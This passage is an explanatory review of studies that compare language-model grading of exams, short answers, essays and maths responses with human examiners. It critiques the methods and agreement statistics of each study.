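GPT-5.5 was fairly good at telling whether a physics answer deserved no marks, partial credit or full marks. It gave zero to 80% of the answers that the examiners had given zero, partial credit to 86% of those with partial credit, and full marks to 87% of those with full marks. It was worse at choosing the exact number of marks, matching the examiners on only 33% of the answers to which they had given partial credit. When both gave partial credit, they differed by 0.72 marks on average. These errors matter because parts with partial credit carried 40% of the available marks.

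Even so, the model's top five candidates at the selection camp were the five on the official team, though it ranked them in a different order. This is encouraging, but it is a single team. Pathak and colleagues also don't report the gap between the fifth and sixth candidates, which affects how hard it was to pick the same team. The camp ranking combined five papers per candidate, so some of the model's errors could cancel.

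On the national exam, where each student sat one paper, the model's top ten included seven of the official top ten, up from three in the first round. Its top 50 included 40 of the official top 50. In quantum mechanics, it gave 34 of the 40 students the same course grade as the examiners and the other six a neighbouring grade.

### Did graphs come first or last in physics?

Pathak and colleagues report exact agreement by exam and mean absolute difference by question type. Questions on data and graphs had the smallest mean absolute difference, but the experimental papers had the lowest exact agreement, at 56%, compared with 75% for the camp's theory papers, 71% for the national exam and 69% for quantum mechanics. Each breakdown has a group of 416 answers, but they don't say whether the two groups are the same.

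It very probably is. Every part of a camp paper has 26 answers, so 416 answers make 16 parts. The only other combination of whole parts that gives 416 is one part from each of the three assessments (350 + 40 + 26), but then at least 15 of the 16 experimental parts would have to count as something other than data and graphs.

The mean absolute difference of 6.6% for all experimental parts is inconsistent with the breakdown by confidence. The difference was 6.9% for the parts that the model graded with high confidence and 25.6% for the rest, so the overall average must lie between those two values. Either the two groups differ by a few parts, or Pathak and colleagues calculated the two sets of figures differently.

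If the groups are the same or nearly the same, the ranking depends on the measure, and the size of the parts can explain why. The three experimental papers had 160 marks in 16 parts, an average of 10 marks per part. The camp's theory papers split the same total into 57 parts, an average of 2.8. One experimental score may cover a table, a graph, a slope and an uncertainty, and exact matches become rarer as the maximum mark rises, as they do for human examiners. When Pathak and colleagues compared the experimental grades component by component, exact agreement was 77%, slightly higher than on the theory papers.

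The same reversal happened with drawings in a university exam in Saudi Arabia. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) compared grades from Claude Opus 4.6 with the course instructor's on 20 handwritten computer graphics midterms. Students wrote in a mix of Arabic and English. For the drawing question, they had to sketch what three graphics commands would produce from five given points.

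| Question type | Marks per part | Exact agreement | Mean absolute difference (marks) | Mean absolute difference (% of maximum) | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Short written | 1 | 65% | 0.16 | 16 | 0.73 |
| Drawing | 3 | 55% | 0.33 | 11 | 0.74 |
| Analysis | 0.5 or 1 | 62% | 0.15 | about 18 | 0.67 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 59% | 0.21 | 21 | 0.65 |

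Drawing ranks last by exact agreement and difference in marks, but second by weighted kappa and difference as a share of the maximum mark. AlGhamdi concludes that the model can't yet replace the instructor on drawings, but on this evidence the model graded drawings no worse than written answers after adjusting for each question's maximum mark. With one drawing question and 20 answers, neither conclusion is secure.

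The model graded multiple choice far better here than on the chemistry exam. Each part was a single choice worth one mark, so the model didn't have to get several ticks right at once. The 99% may be slightly too high, because AlGhamdi's results for the individual questions add up to 97 matches out of 100.

### The Belgian entrance exam

Schaus and Ronval studied the mathematics exam that prospective engineering students in Wallonia must take, using scripts from June 2026. The exam has four tests, with 1,752 scripts in total. A team of four to seven people had graded each test in Gradescope, a platform where graders read each answer on screen and click the rubric items that apply. Schaus and Ronval kept the official point values for each question but reworded the rubrics as yes-or-no criteria.

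Two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, then graded the same images with the same criteria. GLM 5.3 Flash is a compact model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and anyone can download its weights.

| Test | Mean absolute difference, Gemini | Mean absolute difference, GLM | Bias, Gemini | Bias, GLM | Same pass/fail result, Gemini | Same pass/fail result, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
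| Geometry | 4.7% | 6.0% | −2.7% | −0.7% | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| Analysis (calculus) | 5.6% | 11.8% | +1.1% | +9.7% | 89.0% | 77.1% |
| Algebra | 6.0% | 9.5% | −0.4% | +6.0% | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Trigonometry | 7.1% | 12.8% | −3.4% | +5.2% | 85.3% | 81.9% |

The differences are percentages of the maximum for a whole test, so they aren't comparable with the physics figures by question type, which describe single parts.

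Both models did best at grading geometry, but this doesn't show that they graded drawings well, because each test mixed formats and Schaus and Ronval report results only by subject. Many of the geometry criteria concerned equations, coordinates and numerical values, and one question asked for a written proof.

Both models graded the same scripts against the same criteria, so the comparison shows how changing the model can affect grading. GLM was only slightly worse than Gemini in geometry but had twice Gemini's average error in analysis. Schaus and Ronval read GLM's justifications and found it more prone to accept steps in a long derivation because the formulas looked right. The subjects also ranked differently, with analysis second for Gemini and third for GLM.

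Even with Gemini, about one script in nine fell on the other side of the half-marks line from its official score. Nearly all of these scripts had official scores within 1.5 points of the line. Schaus and Ronval ran the study on Gradaly, a grading application that Schaus developed, so they have a stake in the results.

### The double-marked GCSE benchmark

Unlike these exams, the benchmark that Fox and colleagues published in June 2026 has two independent human marks for every answer. It contains 32,534 answers to 328 questions from mock GCSE exams. The models received a generic prompt and ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

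Fox and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa and compared the model's average agreement with the two examiners to the examiners' agreement with each other. In all three subject groups, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. A model with smaller errors than the examiners' will produce this result, because a comparison between two examiners includes the errors of both.

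A simple calculation shows how high the model's agreement could go. Suppose that true differences between answers have variance V, and each examiner adds independent errors with variance E. Because weighted kappa is equivalent to Lin's concordance, the examiners' agreement is

ρ = V / (V + E)

A marker who always gave the true mark would agree with either examiner at

2V / (2V + E) = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

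The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures. The results are only a rough guide because those figures are averages over many questions.

| Subject | Best model | Examiner with examiner | Best model with examiner | Error-free marker with examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

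The best model's agreement was much lower in English than in maths, but it came closest to the estimated limit in English. The lower figure for essays is therefore probably due more to disagreement between examiners than to any weakness of the model. The English results are based on only eight questions. Fox and colleagues picked the best of many models for each subject after seeing the results, which slightly favours the models.

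Fox and colleagues report results only by subject, with no separate figures for handwriting or drawings, so the benchmark can't be used to rank answer formats. All the English answers were typed. In maths, 44% of answers included handwriting, but students wrote on a screen, which gives the model a cleaner image than a scanned page.

All three authors work for Medly AI, which has a commercial interest in automated marking and supplied the questions from its own mock exams. They have released part of the benchmark, so others can check some of the results.

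### Mistakes in the human grades

Some disagreements come from human grading errors. Schaus and Ronval checked the Belgian scripts with the largest gaps between human and model grades and found that graders had occasionally clicked the wrong item in Gradescope. In one kind of error, a blank answer got full marks because the "100% correct" item was next to "question not answered".

Students who lost marks through such slips generally noticed when they reviewed their scripts, and the graders corrected the errors, but students who gained marks never reported them. The official scores are therefore slightly too generous, and a perfectly accurate model would look slightly harsh by comparison.

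Schaus and Ronval suggest that slips like these, together with graders' inconsistency, account for a non-negligible share of the gap between Gemini and the human graders. Gemini was harsher by an average of 1.1 points over 435 scripts. A geometry question is worth about 10 of the 40 points, so for slips alone to explain the gap, graders would have had to give full marks to about 48 blank answers, while the audit found wrong clicks on "several occasions". The audit also covered only scripts with large discrepancies, so it doesn't show how often graders slip in general.

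The chemistry exam had the same one-sided correction, since students rarely complain about points they didn't deserve. Only about a third of the students looked at their graded exams, and they and the instructor found fewer than a handful of wrong decisions.

The Saudi study gives a rough idea of how often the human and the model were each at fault when they disagreed. The two differed by at least half a mark on 116 of 440 grades. AlGhamdi re-examined these against the marking scheme, which led to changes in 11 of the human grades and seven of the model's. Three of the human corrections concerned a single drawing, where the student had put the right shape in the wrong plane. Most of the 116 disagreements remained because neither grade was clearly wrong.

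But AlGhamdi was the human grader, the judge of the disputes and the author of the study. The published results also use the corrected grades. Correcting seven of the model's mistakes before measuring its agreement makes the model look better than it was.

### Why the rankings differ

The chemistry and physics rankings conflict partly because of the choice of measure. Exact agreement is the only measure that both studies report separately for graphs or experimental work. By that measure, graphing came last in chemistry and the experimental papers came last in physics. Data and graphs lead the physics ranking only when the measure is correlation or the size of the error relative to the maximum mark.

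But a change of measure can't explain how much better the physics grades were. In chemistry, o4-mini's grades for the graph carried almost no information about the student's work. In physics, GPT-5.5's grades for data and graphs correlated with the examiners' at 0.96. Some of that correlation comes from pooling parts with different maximum marks, but the grades also matched exactly 77% of the time on the separate experimental components, far more often than they would by chance.

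A better model is a likely reason, since Pathak and colleagues used GPT-5.5 more than a year after OpenAI's o4-mini came out in April 2025. Kortemeyer's comparison comes closest to testing this, because all three systems graded the same 252 thermodynamics exams. Agreement with the teaching assistants improved substantially between the 2024 and 2026 systems, especially for graphical work.

Kortemeyer warns that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. GPT-6 Astra also received the diagrams themselves instead of written descriptions, and it used a new list of 95 yes-or-no criteria. Either change could have improved its grading of graphs.

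Among models of the same generation, the kind of task can matter more than the choice of model. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on work from physics courses. The rank correlation, which measures how closely a model's ordering of answers by quality matches that of human markers, was above 0.6 for structured questions and above 0.83 for plots, but near zero for essays. The pattern held for every model.

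These results support the physics ranking, with plots at the top and extended writing at the bottom. But the material was easier to read than an exam script, because the plots were computer-generated and earlier language models had written the answers to the structured questions. Yeadon and colleagues also caution that comparing model marks with human marks supports only limited conclusions when the human marks are unreliable, which matters most for essays.

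Differences in procedure could have affected the grading of graphs as well. The model in the physics study received the whole submission instead of a single page. In the second round, it was also instructed to go through the submission page by page and note where it had found the evidence for each mark. This should help most when work is spread over several pages, but it is less likely to help a model distinguish a student's curve from the printed grid behind it.

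More detailed rubrics probably explain less of the difference for graphs. The chemistry rubric already divided credit into quarter points, and o4-mini's clearest errors came from misreading the page, which no description of the right answer would prevent. Rubric detail mattered more for conceptual writing and diagrams in physics, where GPT-5.5 had often identified the relevant work but gave it credit too easily.

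Much of the conflict over written answers may come from differences in the kind of writing the studies used. In the chemistry question, students had to give a few facts about a crystal, which a grader can check one by one. In the physics question, they had to justify several verdicts, so the grader had to decide whether each reason was good enough. The essays that Yeadon and colleagues used are even less like a list of facts. A model could therefore grade the chemistry answers well and the physics answers and essays badly.

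None of these studies graded the same chemistry scripts with a newer model while keeping the prompt, rubric and page-by-page procedure unchanged, so their results can't isolate the effect of the model.

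## Tests on written explanations, short answers and essays

In studies of text alone, recent language models came fairly close to human graders on short technical answers. Older models did badly on children's answers about stories, and most models do badly on essays. These studies cover far more questions than the chemistry and physics exams. The exams gave conflicting results on whether models do best on typed text, as people often expect because there is no handwriting to misread and no drawing to interpret, and each exam's result depended heavily on a single question.

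### Children's short answers

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis of 890 results from eight studies, is the largest collection of results on short answers. Every study tested models on the same ten questions, five about science and five about reading passages. Schoolchildren had answered each question in a few dozen words. Each result is the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between the human scores for one question and the scores from one model used in one particular way.

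Kappa can't exceed 1, so equal steps near the top of the scale are harder to gain than steps in the middle. Hardy therefore converted each value to

z = ½ ln[(1 + κ) / (1 − κ)]

and fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

z = a + b₁(reading question) + b₂(decoder) + b₃(human agreement) + b₄(log of model size) + group effects + error

"Human agreement" is the kappa between two human raters on the same question, converted in the same way. The group effects allow each study, model and training method to do unusually well or badly on particular questions. Without them, the regression would treat the 360 results from a single study as independent evidence. The full regression also includes terms for how a model splits text into pieces, since it can split misspelt words in odd ways.

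Reading questions lowered z by about 0.21, so a model that would otherwise reach a kappa of 0.75 would reach about 0.64 on them. This is the most secure finding because the effect was negative and similar in size in every version of the analysis.

The type of model seemed to matter even more. Decoders, the GPT-style models behind today's chatbots, generate text one piece at a time. Encoders such as BERT are older and usually much smaller models that process a whole answer at once and, after training, output a score. Decoders came out 0.39 lower on the z scale, which would turn a kappa of 0.75 into about 0.52. The gap of 0.37 in the paper's abstract is a converted coefficient, not a loss in kappa. Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of the effects, but even that is uncertain here because several versions of the analysis gave an interval that included zero.

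The comparison also doesn't separate the type of model from how researchers trained it. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using answers that people have already scored, whereas prompting only gives the model instructions. Hardy counts 320 results from encoders and 320 from full fine-tuning, and the two numbers match in every study. So it seems that all the encoders had full fine-tuning and none of the decoders did, although some decoders had a lighter form of it. The encoders may have done better only because they were trained on the question.

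Fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones in this collection. The median kappa was between 0.69 and 0.76 in the four studies that used only full fine-tuning, and 0.63 and 0.45 in the two that used only prompting. But the dataset has more than a thousand scored training answers for each question, and a teacher who has just written a new question has none. The newest prompted models in the collection are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, so the size of the gap may be different for newer models.

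Models did not reliably do worse on questions that people scored less consistently. The estimated effect of human agreement was 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. With only ten questions, a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The result is nonetheless surprising, because inconsistent human scores should by themselves lower a model's agreement with them.

One reading question was easy for human raters to grade but hard for models. Children had to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.968, but the best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 only 0.495. Some children wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a feeling or an action in one scene rather than a lasting trait. When Hardy tried several models on this question, they often missed the distinction.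 Giving them more detailed instructions and the full story didn't help much, though Hardy calls this evidence anecdotal.

Published results may make models look better than they are. Hardy found 75 studies that tested modern language models on this dataset, but 65 of them either didn't report QWK or didn't cover all ten questions. Hardy suspects that many researchers left out the questions their models did badly on.

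### Newer models on short answers

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than those in Hardy's collection. Second-year computing students had written short Linux commands, such as ones to find certain files or change who could open them. Three instructors independently graded 1,200 answers. Four models then graded the same answers, using the instructors' rubric and a correct solution.

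Gemini 3.0 Pro agreed best with the average of the three instructors, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.888. The ICC between individual instructors was 0.949. The true gap is slightly wider, because an average of three graders is more reliable than one grader's scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives that average a reliability of about 0.98, so a fourth equally consistent instructor should agree with it at an ICC of roughly 0.97. On questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 points, Gemini's scores differed from the average by 0.10 points on a typical answer, compared with 0.028 points between instructors.

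The researchers sorted the questions into four levels by how much thought a command requires and how much it can change on the computer. The table shows each model's ICC with the instructors when the model had the rubric.

| Model | Looking up information | Basic file changes | Combined commands and permissions | System management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
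| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| GLM 5 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.820 |

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that agreement falls consistently as questions become more demanding, and they recommend human review for the two highest levels. The figures don't support this very well. Gemini's agreement hardly changed between levels, Claude and GLM did worst on basic file changes, and GPT did best on them, so a question's level would be a poor guide to which grades to check.

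The models also gave full marks less often than the instructors did, to between 367 and 452 answers compared with an average of 557. They gave fewer zeros as well. A command usually either works or doesn't, so giving more partial marks meant that some students lost marks for correct answers.

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from the written stage of two Brazilian university entrance exams. A Brazilian model, Sabiá-4, broke each official answer into yes-or-no criteria and judged whether an answer met them. Two people checked 200 of these verdicts. They disagreed with each other on 11, for a kappa of 0.82. The model disagreed with one of them on 21 and with the other on 26, for kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. When the model was wrong, it was usually too lenient, accepting a criterion that the people had rejected.

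These figures are weaker evidence about grading students than they seem, because five AI models wrote the answers. Their prose is fluent and correctly spelt, unlike much of what candidates write under time pressure. The sample also covers only 11 question parts. Santos and colleagues refined the model's instructions by studying its disagreements with human annotators, which would make the result look better than it should if any of the answers they studied were also in the final sample.

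### A marking system built on the curriculum

A model's training may cover a subject well but not what a particular exam board expects. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, tried to fix this for the school-leaving exams in New South Wales, Australia. Their system matches a question to statements in the official syllabus and looks up the official meaning of the question's verb, such as "explain" or "discuss". It then writes marking criteria from this material and scores the answer against each criterion.

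The researchers compared the system with a tutor's marks on 37 economics answers. They also gave GPT-5 the syllabus, the verb definitions and five marked examples, and asked it to mark the same answers directly. This simpler method matched the tutor better than the full system did. It reached 0.81 on Lin's concordance correlation and 0.64 on weighted kappa. (The two measures would normally coincide with quadratic weights, so the kappa probably uses milder ones.)

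The comparison is weak evidence against the system because it covers only one tutor and 37 answers. The tutor also worked under time pressure and made some mistakes, so marks closer to the tutor's aren't always better. But the study gives no reason to think that the extra steps make the marks more accurate. They do make the marks easier to trace to official documents, which was part of the aim.

The system now runs on a commercial study platform, and the company behind the platform helped develop it. In early 2026 the system marked 3,166 answers, and people overrode 92 of those marks, or 2.9%. Xu and colleagues caution that the remaining marks weren't necessarily right, because users may not have checked them.

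### Essays

Research on essay grading long relied on models that are now outdated. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* synthesizes 65 studies up to August 2025. The most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and their agreement with human raters, measured by QWK, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the studies. Some early models graded much more harshly than human raters. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), human raters gave one set of essays an average of about 4.3 out of 6, while ChatGPT's average for the same essays was 1.9.

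In a much more current test, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 18 models with downloadable weights the official rubric and 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. The models gave the same score as the raters on 36% to 49% of essays. The best model, GLM-5.2, had a QWK of 0.60, compared with 0.745 between human raters.

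This exact agreement is barely better than a grader could get without reading the essays. The raters gave 372 of the 1,000 essays a 3, so giving every essay a 3 would match their scores 37% of the time. It would also come within one point of their scores on 85% of essays, about the same as the weakest models.

The strongest commercial models seem to do better. Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.734, both close to the human level. But they scored only 50 essays, and the interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85. GPT-5.5's English results on the GCSE benchmark are also encouraging, but they come from only a few questions.

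All 18 open models scored essays closer to the middle of the scale than the raters did. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while the raters gave those scores to 85%. Essays that the raters gave a 6 averaged 4.0 from the models, and those the raters gave a 1 averaged 2.15. The typical model matched the raters' score on only 3% of the essays they had given a 5 or 6. A model can do this without being harsh or generous overall. Kimi-K2.6 had an average bias of −0.01 but still scored the best essays lower than the raters did and the weakest essays higher.

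Rangel and Davalos conclude that the models are limited mainly by how they use the scale. Their own numbers suggest that this is only part of the problem. The typical model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the raters' scores. If the averages are equal, Lin's concordance, which is equivalent to QWK here, becomes

r × 2(0.62) / (1 + 0.62²) = 0.90r

The narrow spread therefore removes only about a tenth of the correlation. The typical model also put the essays in a substantially different order from the raters, with a rank correlation of just 0.53.

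Much of the difference between how models and humans rank the essays is related to length. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with word count, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays half a point too high and the longest fifth about 0.8 points too low. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn which lengths went with which scores. Length alone then predicted the raters' scores with a QWK of 0.69, better than any of the 18 models. Adjusting the average score of the three best models in the same way gave 0.62, and combining that average with length gave 0.76.

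It isn't clear whether the models' scores or the human raters' scores are more accurate. Longer essays may develop their arguments better, or the raters may have been impressed by length itself. In the second case, the models may have followed the rubric more closely than the raters did, and adding length as a scoring feature would only introduce a human bias. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length this way when the result matters to the student.

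Agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 agreed with one another more than with human assessors in nearly every comparison. The gap between model-model and model-human agreement was small in Rangel and Davalos's test, but taking the median score of several models didn't beat the best single model because the models shared grading tendencies and their errors didn't cancel out.

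Evidence from Estonia is more favourable. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, scored about 1,500 trial exam essays with GPT and Gemini models, using the nine categories of the national rubric. They found that automated scoring could match the performance of human raters and that its scores tended to fall within the human range. Scores are more likely to fall within that range when the two human raters disagree widely.

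Estonian raters sometimes disagree widely. In the real exam for the final school year, an essay gets a third review if the first two scores differ by more than 30%. This happened to 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% had their scores raised, although students who appeal probably have better grounds than most.

### Differences between groups of writers

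A grader can agree well with people on average and still treat some groups unfairly. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested for this on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with equal numbers from native speakers of 11 languages. Gemma-3-27B, fine-tuned on 480 essays about other topics, put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official raters, with a QWK of 0.70.

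Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. This could be bias, but it could also reflect real differences between essays in the same band. The public data give only each essay's band, and the medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5 points. The raters placed 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers', so German speakers' medium essays may have been closer to the top of the medium band. Settling the question would require the raters' original scores.

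GPT-4o can infer a writer's first-language background from an essay's text alone. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), it was right for 75% to 87% of the essays on which it gave a definite answer. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had identified them as non-native. The recognition may not have caused the larger errors, since essays with more obvious signs of a second language may be harder to score.

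Changing the wording of an answer while keeping its content gives a more direct test. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B gave lower scores to essays with informal or non-native phrasing, but wording hardly affected their scores in maths and programming. The maths result is weak evidence that the models ignore wording, because both gave nearly everyone close to full marks and their scores had essentially no correlation with the human scores.

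### How models misjudge text

Models sometimes give credit for the right words instead of the right idea. Xiaoming Zhai, Xuansheng Wu and colleagues at the University of Georgia (2025) studied how the model Mixtral graded middle-school science answers. One question asked what happens to particles when they receive heat energy. If a student mentioned that the temperature had risen, the model tended to grade the answer as if the student knew the particles were moving faster, which a teacher couldn't conclude from what the student had written.

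Zhai calls this "over-inferring". The inference is correct physics, which may be why a model makes it so readily, but the question was meant to test whether the student could make it. Over-inferring could also explain the mostly lenient errors in the Brazilian test and some of the excess marks GPT-5.5 gave in physics.

Mixtral relied on shortcuts especially when it was given graded examples without explanations of the grades. Its accuracy was 33.5% without a human-made rubric and just over 50% with one. Mixtral is far behind current models, so these percentages are out of date, but it is still worth checking whether current models rely on shortcuts too.

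Filling in what a student left unsaid can also be fair. In Xu and colleagues' study, a four-mark question asked for one good and one bad effect of multinational companies on developing countries. One answer was so badly misspelt that the tutor called it incomprehensible and gave it no marks. The automated system worked out that the student was referring to tax avoidance and environmental damage, and gave one mark without inventing the missing explanation.

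The Linux exam shows the opposite error, in which a model infers too little. Some students chose their own file name in one answer and used it correctly in the next. The instructors could see what these students meant, but the models judged each answer separately and took marks off because the name didn't match the reference solution.

Vague criteria leave what counts as good enough up to the model. The Estonian rubric's criteria include a "captivating" title and "rich and unique" vocabulary, and two experienced teachers could reasonably disagree about whether a piece of writing meets either one.

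A precise criterion helps only if it is also correct. Another of Xu and colleagues' questions asked students to discuss the consequences of a worsening current account deficit. The official definition of "discuss" allows points for or against, but the researchers had set their system to require both. One student explained only the harmful consequences, but explained them well. The tutor gave the answer four marks out of four and called it a model response, while the system gave it one.

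## Tests on numerical, symbolic and multiple-choice answers

Models sometimes misgrade numbers, formulas and ticked boxes, even though these answers are usually either right or wrong. They reject right answers written in an unexpected form and accept wrong answers that look nearly right.

### One value, many ways to write it

In the Belgian trigonometry question worked through earlier, the second group of solutions is

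x = ±½ arccos(√3/3) + kπ/2

for any integer k. A student who rewrites cos²(2x) = 1/3 as cos(4x) = −1/3 gets

x = ±¼ arccos(−1/3) + kπ/2

The formulas look different, but both give about 27.4°, 62.6°, 117.4° and 152.6° between 0° and 180°. The student in the worked example wrote kπ instead of kπ/2, which looks almost the same as the official answer but leaves out half the solutions. A grader who went by appearance would accept the student's answer and reject the correct formula with ¼.

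Schaus and Ronval told their models to accept mathematically equivalent work, but the two models still differed most on trigonometry, where the correlation with the official test scores was 0.92 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.77 for GLM 5.3 Flash. Schaus and Ronval attribute this to the many valid ways to transform a trigonometric expression, and to sign and period errors that are hard to spot in dense handwriting. They didn't test this explanation separately.

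Numerical answers raise similar problems. If the exact answer is 2/3, a tolerance of 1% accepts 0.67 but also accepts the wrong answer 0.672. If the answer is 0.5 kg, comparing numbers without their units would reject 500 g, which is correct, and accept 0.5 g, which is wrong.

Partial credit makes grading harder still, because the grader has to find the mistake and decide how many marks to deduct. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared models on perfect and imperfect handwritten solutions, and all of them graded the perfect ones more accurately. GPT-4o, the oldest model, gave perfect solutions exactly the human mark, but its errors on imperfect ones were larger than those of ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and every other model except DeepSeek. Models that solved more of the problems also graded imperfect work more accurately. Solving skill may help with grading, but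 newer models tend to be better at both, so the correlation doesn't prove it.

### Typed answers from a maths tutor

When answers are typed, models don't have to read handwriting. *Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2025) introduced AMMORE, a dataset of about 53,000 answers to school maths questions. Users, mostly in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, sent these answers to Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, in early 2024.

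In one question, students had to fill in the missing number in 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15. The expected answer was 2, but one student wrote "is 2" and another wrote 2/15. The human graders accepted both, but Rori's grading program rejected 2/15. Another student wrote 30/15, which has the same form as 2/15 but is wrong.

Two maths educators reviewed the answers that Rori's program had not accepted and found 1,186 that were right, about 2% of the total. They did not review the answers it had accepted, so their review doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

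Henkel and colleagues removed the answers that matched the key exactly and many that were plainly wrong, then tested several grading methods on the remaining 4,463, which were harder to grade. The language model was GPT-4o, from 2024.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string matching | 79% | 0.44 | 39% |
| Text processing | 96% | 0.90 | 93% |
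| GPT-4o, yes or no only | 94% | 0.86 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with examples | 93% | 0.83 | 81% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 97% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Both rule-based methods, then GPT-4o (yes or no) | 96% | 0.92 | 95% |

The text processing was ordinary software that standardised spacing, capitals and number formats and checked whether expressions were equal. It was more accurate than GPT-4o unless the model reasoned step by step, which put GPT-4o ahead by only about one percentage point. GPT-4o also took 2.8 seconds per answer, compared with 0.006 seconds for text processing. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (2024), reported that the model raised overall accuracy from 98.7% to 99.9%. The journal version reports a rise from 96% to 97%, which matches the table.

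Some disagreements were about what the question was testing. Asked for 3² + 3¹, one student wrote "=6+6 =12". The total is right, but the working is wrong, since 3² + 3¹ is 9 + 3. The educators accepted the answer and GPT-4o rejected it. Either decision is defensible, and the prompt didn't say whether working counted.

### How one wrong grade changes an estimate of mastery

Tutoring software often uses a student's grades to decide what the student should learn next. Henkel and colleagues used Bayesian knowledge tracing to measure how grading errors affect these decisions. After each answer, this method updates the probability that the student knows a skill.

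In their settings, L starts at 0.4. A student who knows the skill answers correctly 70.1% of the time, and one who doesn't guesses correctly 29.9% of the time. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds, L / (1 − L), by 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34, and a wrong answer divides them by the same number. If p is the probability that results, a final step allows for learning during practice:

new L = p + 0.05(1 − p)

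An L of at least 0.9 counts as mastery. The next table applies these rules to a student who answers every question correctly.

| After question | All graded correctly | Only the third wrongly rejected | All wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

A single wrong grade on the third question delays mastery until the fifth. In a lesson on writing decimals as fractions, string matching evidently marked three right answers from one real student as wrong. Henkel and colleagues report an L of 0.913 for this student from human grades and 0.128 from string matching, which are exactly the values for three right answers when all are graded right and when all are graded wrong. String matching fails easily in such a lesson because every decimal has many equivalent fractions.

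String matching led to wrong mastery estimates for 6.9% of students across all lessons, compared with 2.6% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. This gap overstates GPT-4o's benefit, because string matching was by far the weakest method. Henkel and colleagues don't report the corresponding figure for text processing, which graded almost as accurately as GPT-4o.

Wrong grades can also discourage students. One student answered multiple-choice questions correctly but in an unexpected format that string matching would have marked wrong. The student left that lesson and the next one partway through, but began finishing lessons once the expected format was clearer.

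### Algebra with the answer supplied

In *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, Bhandari and Pardos (2025) gave three OpenAI models 18,000 typed solutions to 20 college algebra questions. The prompt included the correct answer, so the models only had to decide whether each solution reached an equivalent answer. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the human graders on 94.4% of solutions, GPT-4.1 nano on 92.3% and GPT-4o on 90.6%. Taking the majority verdict of ten runs raised these figures by at most 1.3 percentage points.

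Despite these averages, results on some questions were very poor. On one question, the human graders accepted 17% of the solutions and GPT-4o accepted 44%. The published figures imply that GPT-4o passed about 36% of the wrong solutions. It agreed with the human graders on 67% of all solutions, but would have agreed on 83% by rejecting every one. GPT-4.1 nano did well on that question, but on another it rejected nearly two thirds of the correct solutions. Bhandari and Pardos suggest that the weak results may be due to differences in notation or to answers having several valid forms, but they didn't examine the misgraded solutions.

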